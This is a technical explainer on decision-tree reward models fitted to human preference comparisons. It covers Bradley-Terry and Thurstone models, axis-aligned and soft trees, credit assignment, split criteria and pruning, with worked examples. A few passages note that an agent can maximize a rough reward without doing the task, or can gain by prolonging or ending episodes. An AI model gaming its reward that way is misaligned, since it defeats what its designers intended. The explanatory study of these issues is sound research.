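# Tree-Structured Reward Models Learned from Human Preference Comparisons

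## What a reward tree is and how comparisons can teach it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward tree is a decision tree that assigns a numerical reward to each moment of the agent's behaviour. It runs a few tests on the state of the agent's surroundings, sometimes together with the action the agent has chosen, and outputs the number stored at the end of the branch those tests select. Researchers fit such trees to human judgements of which of two recorded behaviours is better. Most systems that learn a reward from human judgements represent it with a neural network, which is flexible but very hard to inspect. A person can read a small tree from top to bottom, so its designer has a chance of seeing what the agent will pursue before training starts.

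The reward is the agent's only information about its task, so somebody has to supply a function that computes it. In a video game, the score is often enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the harder example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear which function of them would measure whether the egg is scrambled. A rough formula often fails because the agent can maximize it without scrambling the egg. An algorithm could instead infer the reward from human demonstrations, but few people can demonstrate how a robot with many joints and a very non-human body should move.

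People can usually recognize good behaviour when they see it, but scoring everything the agent does would take far too much of their time, since training can require thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues instead collected a modest number of judgements, fitted a reward function to them and trained the agent on that function. Their raters watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one, which took three to five seconds. A whole experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) cites psychological evidence that people find relative judgements easier than absolute ones and give less variable answers, partly because scoring requires them to remember a scale, and the scale drifts.

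### A tree with three leaves

A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions from one stretch of behaviour, and each entry in it is a timestep. A preference label is a judgement of which of two trajectories is better. The return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards over its timesteps.

Take an invented landing craft with two features, its height above the ground and its downward speed. The tree first tests whether the height is at least 1 metre. If so, the reward is −0.5, a small charge for still being in the air. If the craft is lower than that, a second test checks whether it is descending at 0.5 metres per second or more. Low and fast earns −2, low and slow earns +1. Here is a six-step landing:

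| Timestep | Height (m) | Downward speed (m/s) | Leaf | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 2.0 | high | −0.5 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 1.8 | high | −0.5 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.5 | high | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.4 | low and fast | −2 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | low and slow | +1 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | low and slow | +1 |

The first landing spends three timesteps in the leaf with reward −0.5, one in the leaf with reward −2 and two in the leaf with reward +1, so its return is −1.5. A second craft that brakes earlier, and spends four timesteps high and two low and slow, gets a return of 0. The return depends only on the number of timesteps in each leaf, so the order of events doesn't affect it.

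### From returns to preferences

To learn from labels, one needs a rule that connects returns to the choices people make. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Write G(A) and G(B) for the returns of two trajectories. The probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(G(B) − G(A)))

The two landings' returns differ by 1.5, so the model gives the gentler one a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82, of being preferred. Equal returns give 0.5. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other. Fitting means choosing rewards that make the collected labels as probable as possible. Each label adds the negative logarithm of its predicted probability to a loss. For this pair, that is 0.20 if the rater preferred the gentler landing and 1.70 if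 the rater preferred the other.

Since only the difference counts, adding 10 to every leaf would raise both returns by 60 and change no prediction. Labels on trajectories of equal length therefore cannot determine where zero lies, and Christiano and colleagues normalized their learned rewards to an average of zero. The scale of the rewards does matter. Doubling every leaf reward raises the difference to 3 and the probability to 0.95, so larger rewards describe a more consistent judge. Bewley and colleagues represent this consistency with a separate parameter, a temperature that divides the difference.

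The formula also implies that raters almost never err when the gap is large, which overstates their reliability. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. This assumption lowers the 0.82 to 0.79 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

An older alternative is Thurstone's 1927 model, which treats the quality of each trajectory as normally distributed and calculates the preference probability from the normal distribution. Bewley and Lecue (2022) chose it in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, partly because it provides an estimate of uncertainty, which helps in deciding which pair to show a person next. They had tried Bradley-Terry first, but it gave most trajectories scores near zero and a few outliers scores several orders of magnitude larger, and a single mistaken label could reshuffle the ranking.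 When Bewley and colleagues returned to Bradley-Terry some months later, however, they found that the choice of model made little difference. The earlier trouble may have come more from the fitting procedures, which differed, than from the model.

### Axis-aligned trees and soft trees

Before these papers, learned reward functions were mostly either linear formulas, which are readable but can express little, or neural networks. In a paper posted in December 2021, Bewley and Lecue used a decision tree, which falls between the two. Their tree is axis-aligned, meaning that every test compares one feature with one threshold, as in the landing example. Each leaf therefore covers a box in the space of features. For example, "low and slow" is a rectangle on a chart of height against speed. In October 2022, Bewley and colleagues kept this form but changed how the tree grows and applied it to simulated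 aircraft handling.

The second family appeared at almost the same time. Kalra and Brown (2022) proposed a soft tree in the workshop paper *Interpretable Reward Learning via Differentiable Decision Trees* and developed it in a longer 2023 paper, revised in October 2024. Each test in a soft tree outputs a probability of going left rather than a firm yes or no, so every input travels down every branch to some degree. A leaf's path probability is the product of the probabilities along the way to it, and the soft reward is the average of all leaf rewards weighted by path probability.

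At timestep 4, the craft is just under the height threshold. A soft version of the landing tree might assign probability 0.4 to "high" and 0.6 to "low", and then, within "low", 0.9 to "fast". The path probabilities are then 0.4 for high, 0.54 for low and fast, and 0.06 for low and slow, and the soft reward is −1.22. An alternative is the hard reward, which is the reward of the most probable leaf, in this case −2.

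*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already described training soft trees as policies, the rules by which an agent picks its actions, and then converting them into ordinary trees. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) give reasons for using a tree to represent the reward instead. A policy tree shows what triggers an action but not why the agent learned to take it, and a policy is tied to one body and one environment in a way that a reward is not.

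Their objection to axis-aligned trees is that someone has to prepare sensible features by hand. A threshold on height is meaningful, but a threshold on one pixel of an 84-by-84 video frame means almost nothing. Each test in a soft tree can use a weighted sum of all the pixels instead, but this makes the test harder to interpret, because nobody can put a weighted sum of thousands of pixels into a sentence.

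### What a label leaves open

The two families address the same problem in different ways. Each label applies to a whole trajectory, but the tree has to reward single timesteps. A rater who prefers the gentler landing doesn't specify that the problem with the other one was timestep 4, so the same label would also fit a tree that penalized high speed at any height. Only many comparisons among varied trajectories can separate such explanations, and some may remain indistinguishable even then.

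A second problem with an axis-aligned tree is that its tests have no useful gradient. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Raising the speed threshold in the landing tree from 0.5 to 0.6 moves no timestep to a different leaf, so the loss doesn't change. Once the threshold passes 1.4, timestep 4 switches from "fast" to "slow" and the return jumps from −1.5 to +1.5. The loss is either flat or jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. The leaf rewards are easier to learn because, for fixed tests, the return is a weighted sum of them. Bewley and Lecue avoid gradients for the tests and build the tree in stages, starting from a score for each whole trajectory. Kalra and Brown make the tests soft, so that a small parameter change always changes the output slightly and one loss can train everything together.

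This obstacle can sometimes be overcome. Paleja, Niu and colleagues developed a procedure, intended for autonomous driving, that optimizes a sparse, tree-like policy directly with gradient-based reinforcement learning. However, their trees choose actions rather than infer rewards from comparisons.

### Do people add up moments?

Both kinds of reward tree assume that a human rater judges each timestep separately, adds up the judgements with equal weight and compares the totals. In an appendix, Bewley and Lecue defend the sum as simple and mathematically convenient, but concede that it may seriously misdescribe how people judge.

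One of their doubts concerns the peak-end effect. People tend to remember the most intense part of a video and the last part, so they give those timesteps extra weight. Another concerns anchoring, where the first of two clips affects how people judge the second. Bewley and Lecue showed the two videos side by side, on a loop and with no time limit, which should remove the effect of order and may weaken the peak-end effect.

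They also raise a more fundamental doubt, which no such arrangement resolves. People judge by what nearly happened or what they expect to happen next, and neither is in the recording. If a rater marks a landing down because the craft almost tipped over, the fitting procedure has to attribute the low rating to states the craft did visit. A leaf can then carry a penalty that has little to do with the states inside its box.

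In response to this worry, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose a rival model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*: people respond to regret, the amount by which behaviour falls short of the best available. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, while the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Summed reward favours the first car because it has not yet lost any reward.

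In a deterministic environment, a clip's regret is the best return obtainable from its start, minus the sum of the return it earned and the best return obtainable from its end. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the goal is five steps away. A clip that moves two steps towards the goal earns −2 and leaves −3 to come, so its regret is −5 − (−5) = 0. A clip that moves two steps away also earns −2 but leaves −7 to come, so its regret is 4. The summed model gives each clip a 0.5 probability of being preferred because their returns are equal, while the logistic formula applied to regret gives the clip that moves towards the goal a probability of 0.98. In a grid world with human raters, the regret model predicted the labels better than the summed model and led to better policies.

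This criticism applies most strongly to short clips. Knox and colleagues note that the two models coincide when both trajectories start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no randomness. Bewley and Lecue compare complete episodes of fixed length, which removes the problem of the unseen future but not that of different starting positions. Regret is also harder to learn from, because the learner must recompute the best obtainable return whenever the candidate reward changes.

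A reward tree also fails when the reward depends on past events that the recorded state leaves out. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which treasure is worth something only if the agent has already collected a key, but the recorded state contains only the agent's position. No tree over position can represent this reward, however many labels it is trained on. The paper instead uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a hidden memory from step to step. Adding a "has the key" feature would let a tree represent the reward, but the designer would have to know in advance that the key matters.

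Another option is to influence how raters judge clips. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed some people the summed reward of each clip and taught others to calculate it. Both groups gave labels that fitted the summed model significantly better than those of untreated raters. Showing the sum also improved the learned rewards at most training set sizes, but it requires knowing the true reward, in which case the labels are unnecessary. Teaching people to calculate the sum is feasible in practice, but the rewards learned from their labels did comparatively badly.

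Summing the rewards is still the common choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) applies the Bradley-Terry model to each segment's total reward, and *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) adds up a neural network's step-by-step rewards over a course of treatment.

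## Fitting an axis-aligned tree to a set of comparisons

Bewley and Lecue fit their tree in four stages. They give each trajectory a single score, divide that score among its timesteps to get the reward of each leaf, add tests to the tree one at a time, and finally remove the tests that contribute too little. Searching all possible trees for the one that best fits the labels would take far too long, so they give each stage a simpler objective. Bewley and colleagues kept this sequence but changed the model used to compute the scores and the rule for choosing tests.

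One small example can run through all four stages. A robot moves around a room, and its true reward is 1 for each timestep it spends within a metre of a goal and 0 for each timestep elsewhere. The learner doesn't know this. It has three recorded trajectories of four timesteps each:

| Trajectory | Timesteps near the goal | Timesteps far from it | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1 |
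| C | 0 | 4 | 0 |

A rater has compared all three pairs and got them right, preferring A to B, A to C and B to C.

### Scoring whole trajectories

The first stage ignores the timesteps and estimates a return g for each trajectory, where g should be higher for trajectories that raters tend to prefer. Psychologists and economists solved this problem long before reward learning existed, and the two reward tree papers use different standard solutions.

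In Bewley and Lecue's version, a label is a number y between 0 and 1 that expresses how confident the rater is that the first trajectory is better. They use Case V of Thurstone's model, which assumes that every difference in quality has a standard deviation of 1. A confidence of y then corresponds to a gap of Φ⁻¹(y) between the two scores, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A confidence of 0.9, for instance, asks for a gap of 1.28. Certainty would ask for an infinite gap, so they keep every y a small distance away from 0 and 1. The return estimates are the scores whose gaps come closest to all these targets:

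minimize the sum over labelled pairs of [Φ⁻¹(y) − (g(first) − g(second))]²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with a closed-form solution. The solution is unique under two conditions. First, the zero point must be fixed, for example by requiring an average of 0, because the labels don't determine it. Second, the comparisons must link all the trajectories, directly or through others. Bewley and Lecue ensure this by including in each new pair at least one trajectory that already has a label.

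If the rater in the example is 90% confident each time, the estimates are 0.85 for A, 0 for B and −0.85 for C. The order is right, but the estimates are evenly spaced, whereas the true returns are 3, 1 and 0. Three equally confident labels give the order but not the distances. Least squares also counts the fitted gap of 1.71 between A and C as an error because it exceeds the target of 1.28, even though a larger gap agrees more strongly with the rater.

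Bewley and colleagues instead minimize the Bradley-Terry loss, which for each label is

log(1 + exp(g(loser) − g(winner)))

This loss never penalizes a gap for being too large. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C give a total loss of 0.75. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 lowers it to 0.27, and doubling again lowers it to 0.04. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite set of scores is the best one. This happens whenever some ranking agrees with every label, because scaling up scores that follow that ranking always lowers the loss. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* treats this as a case of complete separation in logistic regression.

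*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates a 1957 theorem by Ford as a property of a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. A finite best fit exists if and only if one can follow the arrows from any trajectory to any other. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that it isn't enough for the comparisons to connect all the trajectories regardless of the arrows' direction. For example, if one trajectory is never beaten, no arrow leads to it, so no finite best fit exists.

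*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) secures Ford's condition by requiring that each item in a compared pair has beaten the other at least once. Reward trees cannot meet this requirement, because neither procedure shows a rater the same pair twice. Without repeated pairs, the condition can hold only if the preferences contain cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Human raters may produce some cycles, but in most of their experiments Bewley and colleagues took labels from a program that always prefers the higher true return, which can produce a cycle only among exact ties. Ford's condition therefore almost certainly failed throughout those experiments.

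They still get finite scores by stopping gradient descent once the average loss changes by less than 0.00001 from one step to the next. They then shift the scores and rescale them so that their standard deviation equals the average trajectory length. In the example, gradient descent from equal scores always leaves A, B and C evenly spaced, so shifting and rescaling gives about 9.8, 4.9 and 0 however long the descent runs. Dividing these scores by four timesteps gives credits per timestep with a standard deviation of 1, which is a convenient size for a reward.

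Rescaling fixes the overall size but not the proportions. If four trajectories are each compared only with their neighbours in the ranking, the first gradient step raises the best and lowers the worst but leaves the middle two tied, because their wins and losses cancel. Later steps separate the middle two, so the size of their gap relative to the others depends on when the descent stops.

The missing maximum may also explain the outliers that Bewley and Lecue got from Bradley-Terry. They fitted the model with two algorithms that usually work with strengths, which are the exponentials of the scores used here. Scores of 8, 4 and 0 correspond to strengths of about 2,981, 55 and 1. Bewley and Lecue's appendix doesn't mention taking logarithms. If they divided up strengths instead of scores, a few trajectories would have had far larger values than the rest. This is a conjecture, but it fits Bewley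 and colleagues' later finding that the two models give much the same result.

For the remaining stages, we assume that the return estimates equal the true returns, 3, 1 and 0, so any new error comes from those stages.

### One sign for every reward

Before going on, Bewley and colleagues shift the return estimates so that either the lowest is 0 and none is negative, or the highest is 0 and none is positive. Each leaf reward will be an average of these estimates, divided by trajectory length, so the leaf rewards all have the same sign too.

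The choice between positive and negative rewards matters when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. If every reward is positive, the agent can gain by prolonging the episode, and if every reward is negative, it can gain by ending early. In the landing task of Bewley and colleagues, an episode usually ends because the aircraft reaches the runway, so they chose negative rewards. For their other two tasks, which always last 20 timesteps, they chose positive rewards because they found such trees easier to read, since a reader doesn't have to weigh "more of a penalty" against "less of a bonus". They stress that this readability benefit is only their impression and that nobody has tested it.

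In the example, the estimates 3, 1 and 0 already satisfy the positive version. The negative version would subtract 3 from each, giving 0, −2 and −3. This would lower every leaf reward by 0.75 and leave the difference between leaves unchanged.

Bewley and colleagues argue that the shift cannot affect how well a tree reproduces the labels. That is true when trajectories have equal length, but not quite when lengths vary, as in their landing task. For example, a tree with a single leaf ranks longer trajectories above shorter ones if its reward is positive, and below them if its reward is negative. The designer who chooses the sign therefore makes a small assumption about whether long episodes are good, before the tree has learned anything.

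### Dividing a score among timesteps

The next stage needs the reward of each leaf. Suppose for now that the tree has one test, whether the robot is within a metre of the goal, and so two leaves, near and far. Since the labels don't show which timesteps earned a trajectory's score, Bewley and Lecue make what they regard as the weakest assumption, that every timestep contributed equally. This is uniform credit assignment. The reward of a leaf is then the average credit of all the timesteps in it:

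r(leaf) = Σ n(i, leaf) · g(i)/T(i) / Σ n(i, leaf)

Here g(i) is the return estimate of trajectory i, T(i) is its length, n(i, leaf) is the number of its timesteps in the leaf, and both sums run over all trajectories.

Each timestep of A gets 3/4 = 0.75, each timestep of B gets 0.25 and each timestep of C gets 0. The near leaf contains three timesteps from A and one from B:

r(near) = (3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25) / 4 = 0.625

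The far leaf contains one timestep from A, three from B and four from C:

r(far) = (1 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0) / 8 = 0.1875

The true rewards are 1 near the goal and 0 far from it. The tree still assigns a higher reward to the near leaf, and the predicted returns, 2.06 for A, 1.19 for B and 0.75 for C, are in the right order. But the difference between the leaves has shrunk from 1 to 0.44, because A's single timestep far from the goal is credited with part of A's high return, and B's single timestep near the goal is marked down for B's mediocre one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the true returns would give A a 0.88 chance of beating B, while the tree gives it 0.71.

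With two leaves, true rewards of 1 and 0, correct return estimates and trajectories of equal length, the size of this bias has a simple formula. Let p be the share of its time that a trajectory spends near the goal and m the average of p over all trajectories. The learned difference between the leaves is

variance of p / (m × (1 − m))

In the example the shares are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, their variance is 0.097 and m is 1/3, which gives 0.44 again. The formula equals 1 only if every trajectory stays entirely in one leaf, and it approaches 0 as the trajectories become alike. So uniform credit works best on data in which some trajectories are consistently good and others consistently bad, and it blurs the reward when every trajectory mixes good and bad parts. But it doesn't reverse the order of the two leaves, because a variance is never negative.

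The bias can be more harmful when the tree has more leaves. Suppose the robot always reaches the goal through a corridor. One trajectory spends two timesteps in the corridor and two at the goal, for a return of 2, while another spends all four elsewhere, for a return of 0. Uniform credit gives both the corridor and the goal a reward of 0.5 per timestep, so a robot that stops in the corridor earns as much as one that reaches the goal. Adding a trajectory that spends all four timesteps in the corridor and returns 0 lowers the corridor's reward to 0.17 and leaves the goal's at 0.5. Crediting the corridor for the goal's reward is an example of causal confusion, to which Bewley and Lecue attribute failures of some of their own trees.

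### Alternatives that the authors rejected

In the example there is an obviously better way to set the rewards. The returns give three equations in two unknowns:

3 r(near) + r(far) = 3
r(near) + 3 r(far) = 1
4 r(far) = 0

They have the exact solution r(near) = 1 and r(far) = 0. When no exact solution exists, least squares finds the closest fit. Bewley and Lecue used this method at first but gave it up for two reasons.

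One was brittleness. Leaves visited only by very good or very bad trajectories, sometimes for a single timestep, received extreme rewards, while many other leaves received rewards close to zero. The example reproduces this if another test puts A's one far timestep into a leaf of its own. There are now three equations and three unknowns, and with perfect return estimates least squares gives the new leaf its true reward of 0. But if B's return estimate is 0.5 instead of 1, least squares lowers the near reward to 0.5 and must give the new leaf 1.5 to keep A's total at 3. If B's estimate is 1.5, the new leaf gets −1.5. An error of half a point in B's estimate thus becomes an error of one and a half points in a leaf that B never visited. Uniform credit gives the new leaf 0.75 in every case, which is also wrong, but the error does not change with B's estimate. Bewley and Lecue preferred this stable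 error because labels from people always contain mistakes.

The other reason was speed. Under least squares, each leaf's reward depends on all the others, so the algorithm has to solve the whole system again for every threshold it considers. Under uniform credit, splitting a leaf changes only the rewards of the two new leaves, so Bewley and Lecue could use a fast, off-the-shelf regression tree program almost unchanged.

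Bewley and Lecue also tried to skip the return estimates by using TrueSkill, an algorithm that Microsoft developed to rate individual video game players from the results of team matches. They treated each leaf as a player, each trajectory as a team and each label as a match result. TrueSkill can account for players who join for only part of a match, which let them represent the fraction of time a trajectory spends in each leaf. For a fixed tree, the rewards were robust and highly plausible. But splitting a leaf changes the number of players in a team, so TrueSkill has to start again, which took on the order of seconds for each threshold. In one of their tasks, a small maze, a hundred trajectories of 200 timesteps offer up to 20,000 thresholds for a single feature. At one second each, a single pass over that feature would take more than five hours. TrueSkill's success on fixed trees suggests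 growing the tree with the fast method and then recomputing the leaf rewards with TrueSkill, which neither paper tries.

### Choosing the tests

The example so far has assumed the test at one metre, but the algorithm has to find it. The tree starts as a single leaf that contains every timestep. At each step, the algorithm tries every leaf, every feature and every threshold that would separate the recorded timesteps differently, and keeps the best split. The search is greedy, meaning it doesn't consider which splits might follow.

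Bewley and Lecue add up the squared differences between each timestep's credit and its leaf's reward across all leaves, and choose the split that reduces this total most. Bewley and colleagues call this the variance criterion, although the total is strictly a residual sum of squares. CART, a standard algorithm for regression trees, uses the same criterion.

With one leaf, the reward is the average credit, 0.333. The four timesteps of A have a credit of 0.75, those of B 0.25 and those of C 0, and the residual is

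4 × (0.75 − 0.333)² + 4 × (0.25 − 0.333)² + 4 × (0 − 0.333)² = 1.167

After the split at one metre, the near leaf contributes 0.188 and the far leaf 0.469, for a total of 0.656.

Bewley and colleagues introduced a criterion that directly counts the labels the tree predicts incorrectly. This is the 0-1 loss, with ties treated as errors. A tree with one leaf gives all three trajectories the same return, so it gets all three labels wrong. After the split, the predicted returns are in the right order and there are no errors.

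This split scores well on both criteria, but they measure different things. The variance criterion improves when a tree sorts timesteps by the trajectory they came from, which isn't the designer's aim. Suppose A and B each have one far timestep between one and two metres from the goal. A threshold at two metres then puts four timesteps of A, two of B and none of C in the near leaf, and the residual falls to 0.417. Two metres therefore scores better on the variance criterion than the correct one metre. The 0-1 loss is 0 for both thresholds, so it doesn't distinguish them. If a fourth trajectory stayed between one and two metres and lost to both A and B, one metre would score better on both criteria.

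The two criteria also stop tree growth at different points. Once the tree has the test at one metre, isolating A's remaining far timestep would lower the residual from 0.656 to 0.295. The variance criterion would favour this split, which would give the new leaf a reward of 0.75, higher than the goal's. Under the 0-1 loss, growth stops because there are no errors left to correct. Bewley and Lecue grow the tree to a fixed maximum size, while Bewley and colleagues stop when no single split reduces the loss or the tree reaches 100 leaves.

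The 0-1 criterion takes more computation than the variance criterion, because every split changes the predicted return of each trajectory that visits the leaf, and the algorithm has to check the affected labels again. In one of the flight tasks of Bewley and colleagues, a finished dataset holds 200 trajectories of 20 timesteps, with 30 features and 1,000 labels, so the first split has up to about 120,000 candidates. The variance criterion can rate each candidate from the timesteps in a single leaf, without using the labels. However, the 0-1 criterion scored better on most measures in all three flight tasks. Bewley and colleagues also tried the Bradley-Terry loss, which accounts for the strength of each predicted preference, but it was far slower than the 0-1 criterion and prone to overfitting.

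Counting errors can miss two tests that improve the ranking only in combination. For example, speed may matter only near the ground, and neither a test on speed nor one on height may help alone. If no single test reduces the number of errors, the tree stops growing before it reaches the pair. Bewley and colleagues list moving beyond greedy splitting as future work.

### Cutting the tree back

A large tree can fit accidents of the data, and nobody can read it. The last stage therefore removes tests one at a time, merging two leaves into one each time, until only the root remains. This produces a series of smaller and smaller trees, and the algorithm keeps the one with the lowest value of

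loss + α × number of leaves

where α is the price of a leaf. In both papers the loss at this stage comes from the labels. For Bewley and Lecue, this is the first point since the return estimates at which the labels have any influence, because their splits look only at the credits. Pruning can remove a bad test, but it cannot put a better one in its place.

Bewley and colleagues use the 0-1 loss again, with α set to 0.005. Their formula counts incorrect labels, but their charts show the loss as a share of all labels. If the formula uses the share, a leaf has to correct at least 0.5% of the labels to stay, or five out of 1,000. In the example, the tree with two leaves, near and far, has the lowest score at 0 + 0.010, compared with 1 + 0.005 for a single leaf and 0 + 0.015 for a tree with the extra leaf for A's stray timestep.

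Even with α at zero, pruning can shrink the tree, because a test that corrected several labels when it was added may become useless once later tests correct the same labels.

### Trees for single items

Most of the difficulty so far arises because each label covers many timesteps. If a rater instead compares two single items, each is a trajectory of length 1 and falls into exactly one leaf. That leaf gets the whole score, so uniform credit is exact. Recent work on preference trees has mostly addressed this easier problem.

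Leenders and colleagues (2025), in *DT-PBO*, build a tree for finding a person's favourite option with as few questions as possible. Their method has no stage of return estimates. It chooses splits from the comparisons themselves, with a consistency score:

|pairs with the winner above the threshold and the loser below − pairs the other way round| / all pairs in the leaf

A score of 1 means the threshold separates every winner from its loser in the same direction, and a score of 0 means the threshold has no consistent relation to the preferences.

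*An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (Quadt, Čule et al., 2026) gives an example with three options at positions 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 on one feature. The person prefers the middle option to both others and the left option to the right one. A threshold at 0.3 separates two pairs, but the winner is on the right in one and on the left in the other, so the score is 0. A threshold at 0.6 also separates two pairs, and the winner is on the left in both, so the score is 2/3 and the algorithm splits there. A second split at 0.3 then separates the left and middle options, the only pair still together.

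A pair with one item on each side of a split doesn't affect the splits below it, but it does help set the leaf values. Leenders and colleagues prove that leaving these pairs out of later splits loses nothing when the difference between the two sides outweighs all the variation within them, and otherwise accept it as an approximation. Each split leaves fewer pairs for the splits below it, so the tree stops growing by itself and needs no size penalty. This way of handling pairs doesn't carry over directly to trajectories, because a single trajectory can have timesteps on both sides of a split. In the robot example, trajectory B has timesteps on both sides of the one-metre line, so the pair of A and B is neither on one side of the line nor cleanly divided by it.

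The leaf values are fitted by maximizing a Thurstone-type likelihood with a penalty on the sum of their squares, which represents a prior belief that the values lie near zero. The penalty also keeps the best values finite, even for perfectly consistent answers, because widening a gap between values improves the fit by less and less while the penalty keeps growing. Reward trees could use the same penalty, since it does not depend on single items, and it would replace a stopping rule with a stated assumption.

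Leenders and colleagues compared the tree with Gaussian processes, the usual and much less readable model for this task, on eight mathematical test functions. The tree did better on three functions, roughly as well on three and worse on two. The two on which it did worse were smooth functions, which a tree can only approximate with steps, and its disadvantage on such functions grew with the number of features. On real rankings of sushi, the tree predicted 88.8% of held-out comparisons and the Gaussian process 89.5%. The tree cannot represent indifference between two options.

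The most practical test used pairs of synthetic patient messages that clinicians had ranked by urgency. A language model extracted features such as chest pain or breathing trouble, and the tree learned from those features. The tree ranked 69.9% of pairs of new messages correctly, compared with 65.0% for the language model alone, but earlier work on the same data had reached 73% with a fine-tuned language model. The tree's accuracy on the training messages was 84.0%, which suggests some overfitting.

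Older methods instead train a tree to predict which of two items wins from the difference between their features. Such a tree explains single choices but doesn't show which items are best overall, and it treats a one-unit difference in a feature as equally important at every level of that feature. DT-EMOA, a 2023 method for optimization with several competing goals, works this way. RF-EMOA, from 2025, replaces the single tree with a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees. A forest can estimate its uncertainty, which helps in choosing the next question, but nobody can read it as one set of rules.

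Quadt and colleagues replaced DT-EMOA's tree with the one from Leenders and colleagues. Their program runs four rounds of comparisons, with as many comparisons per round as there are goals, so a problem with three goals takes 12. In the benchmarks, simulated decision-makers answered all of them. The program kept the decision-maker's favourite solution within reach more often than DT-EMOA and a Gaussian process method did, though the average solution in its final set was slightly worse. Bewley and Lecue used about 600 labels for each reward tree, and Bewley and colleagues used 1,000. The tasks differ too much to compare these numbers fairly, but an answer about a single item leaves far less to infer than an answer about a whole trajectory.

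## Training a soft tree by gradient descent

Bewley and Lecue's four stages run one after another, and only pruning can correct an earlier stage. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Learn Interpretable Reward Functions?*, a version of their longer paper under another title, Kalra and Brown (2023) fix only the shape of the tree in advance. They then adjust all the tests and leaf rewards together, in small steps that make the labels more probable. This requires no return estimates, and any test can change until training ends.

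The tree comes from *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017), in which Frosst and Hinton wanted an image classifier whose decisions people could follow. On handwritten digits, a tree of depth 8 reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on the correct answers alone and 96.76% when also trained to imitate a neural network, which reached 99.21%. Every training image had a target, but a reward tree has no target for any single state, only judgements on pairs of trajectories, so Kalra and Brown had to connect those judgements to the nodes and leaves.

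### From an input to a reward

Each internal node holds one weight for every number in the input, plus a bias b. For an input x, the probability of taking the left branch is

p(x) = σ(β(w · x + b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. The parameter β sets its steepness. If the weighted sum plus bias is 0.2, the node goes left with probability 0.55 when β is 1 and 0.88 when β is 10. Frosst and Hinton added β to avoid very soft decisions. Multiplying the weights and bias by ten would have the same effect as setting β to 10, so β doesn't let the tree represent any new functions. It matters because training tends to keep weights small, especially with weight decay, which pulls them towards zero at every step. Kalra and Brown use weight decay in their image tasks.

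If only one weight is non-zero, the node compares a single feature with a threshold, and a large β makes the comparison nearly as sharp as a test in an axis-aligned tree. With several non-zero weights, the boundary is tilted. A node for a 28-by-28 image has 784 weights, one per pixel.

For Atari games, where an input is four successive frames of 84 by 84 pixels (28,224 numbers), Kalra and Brown use a convolutional node. It slides a 7-by-7 filter over the frames two pixels at a time and computes a weighted sum at each position. A function called a leaky ReLU then shrinks the negative sums and leaves the positive ones unchanged. A second weighted sum and a sigmoid turn the results into a routing probability. The filter can respond to the same small pattern anywhere on the screen, which suits games with moving objects, but the node no longer has one weight per pixel for a person to inspect.

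A tree of depth d has 2^d − 1 internal nodes and 2^d leaves. A trajectory's return is the sum of its soft rewards. Each label contributes the Bradley-Terry loss −log P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the rater's choice.

Bewley and colleagues used the same loss for the neural network they compared with their axis-aligned trees, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still uses it. One can train a soft tree with standard code for a neural reward model by replacing the network with the tree.

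### Following one label back through the tree

The robot in the earlier example earns a reward of 1 for each timestep within a metre of the goal. Its tree now has one soft node that reads the distance x, with weight −1, bias 2 and β = 1, so the probability of "near" is p(x) = σ(2 − x). This probability is 0.5 at two metres, one metre farther out than the correct boundary. For now, each leaf holds one freely adjustable number, 1 for near and 0 for far. A rater prefers trajectory A, with distances of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 metres, to a trajectory D that stays at 1.5 metres for all four timesteps.

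The node assigns a probability of being near of 0.82 to a timestep at 0.5 metres and 0.62 to one at 1.5 metres. The returns are 3.08 for A and 2.49 for D, so the tree gives the rater's choice a probability of P = 0.64. Training has to adjust the parameters to raise P.

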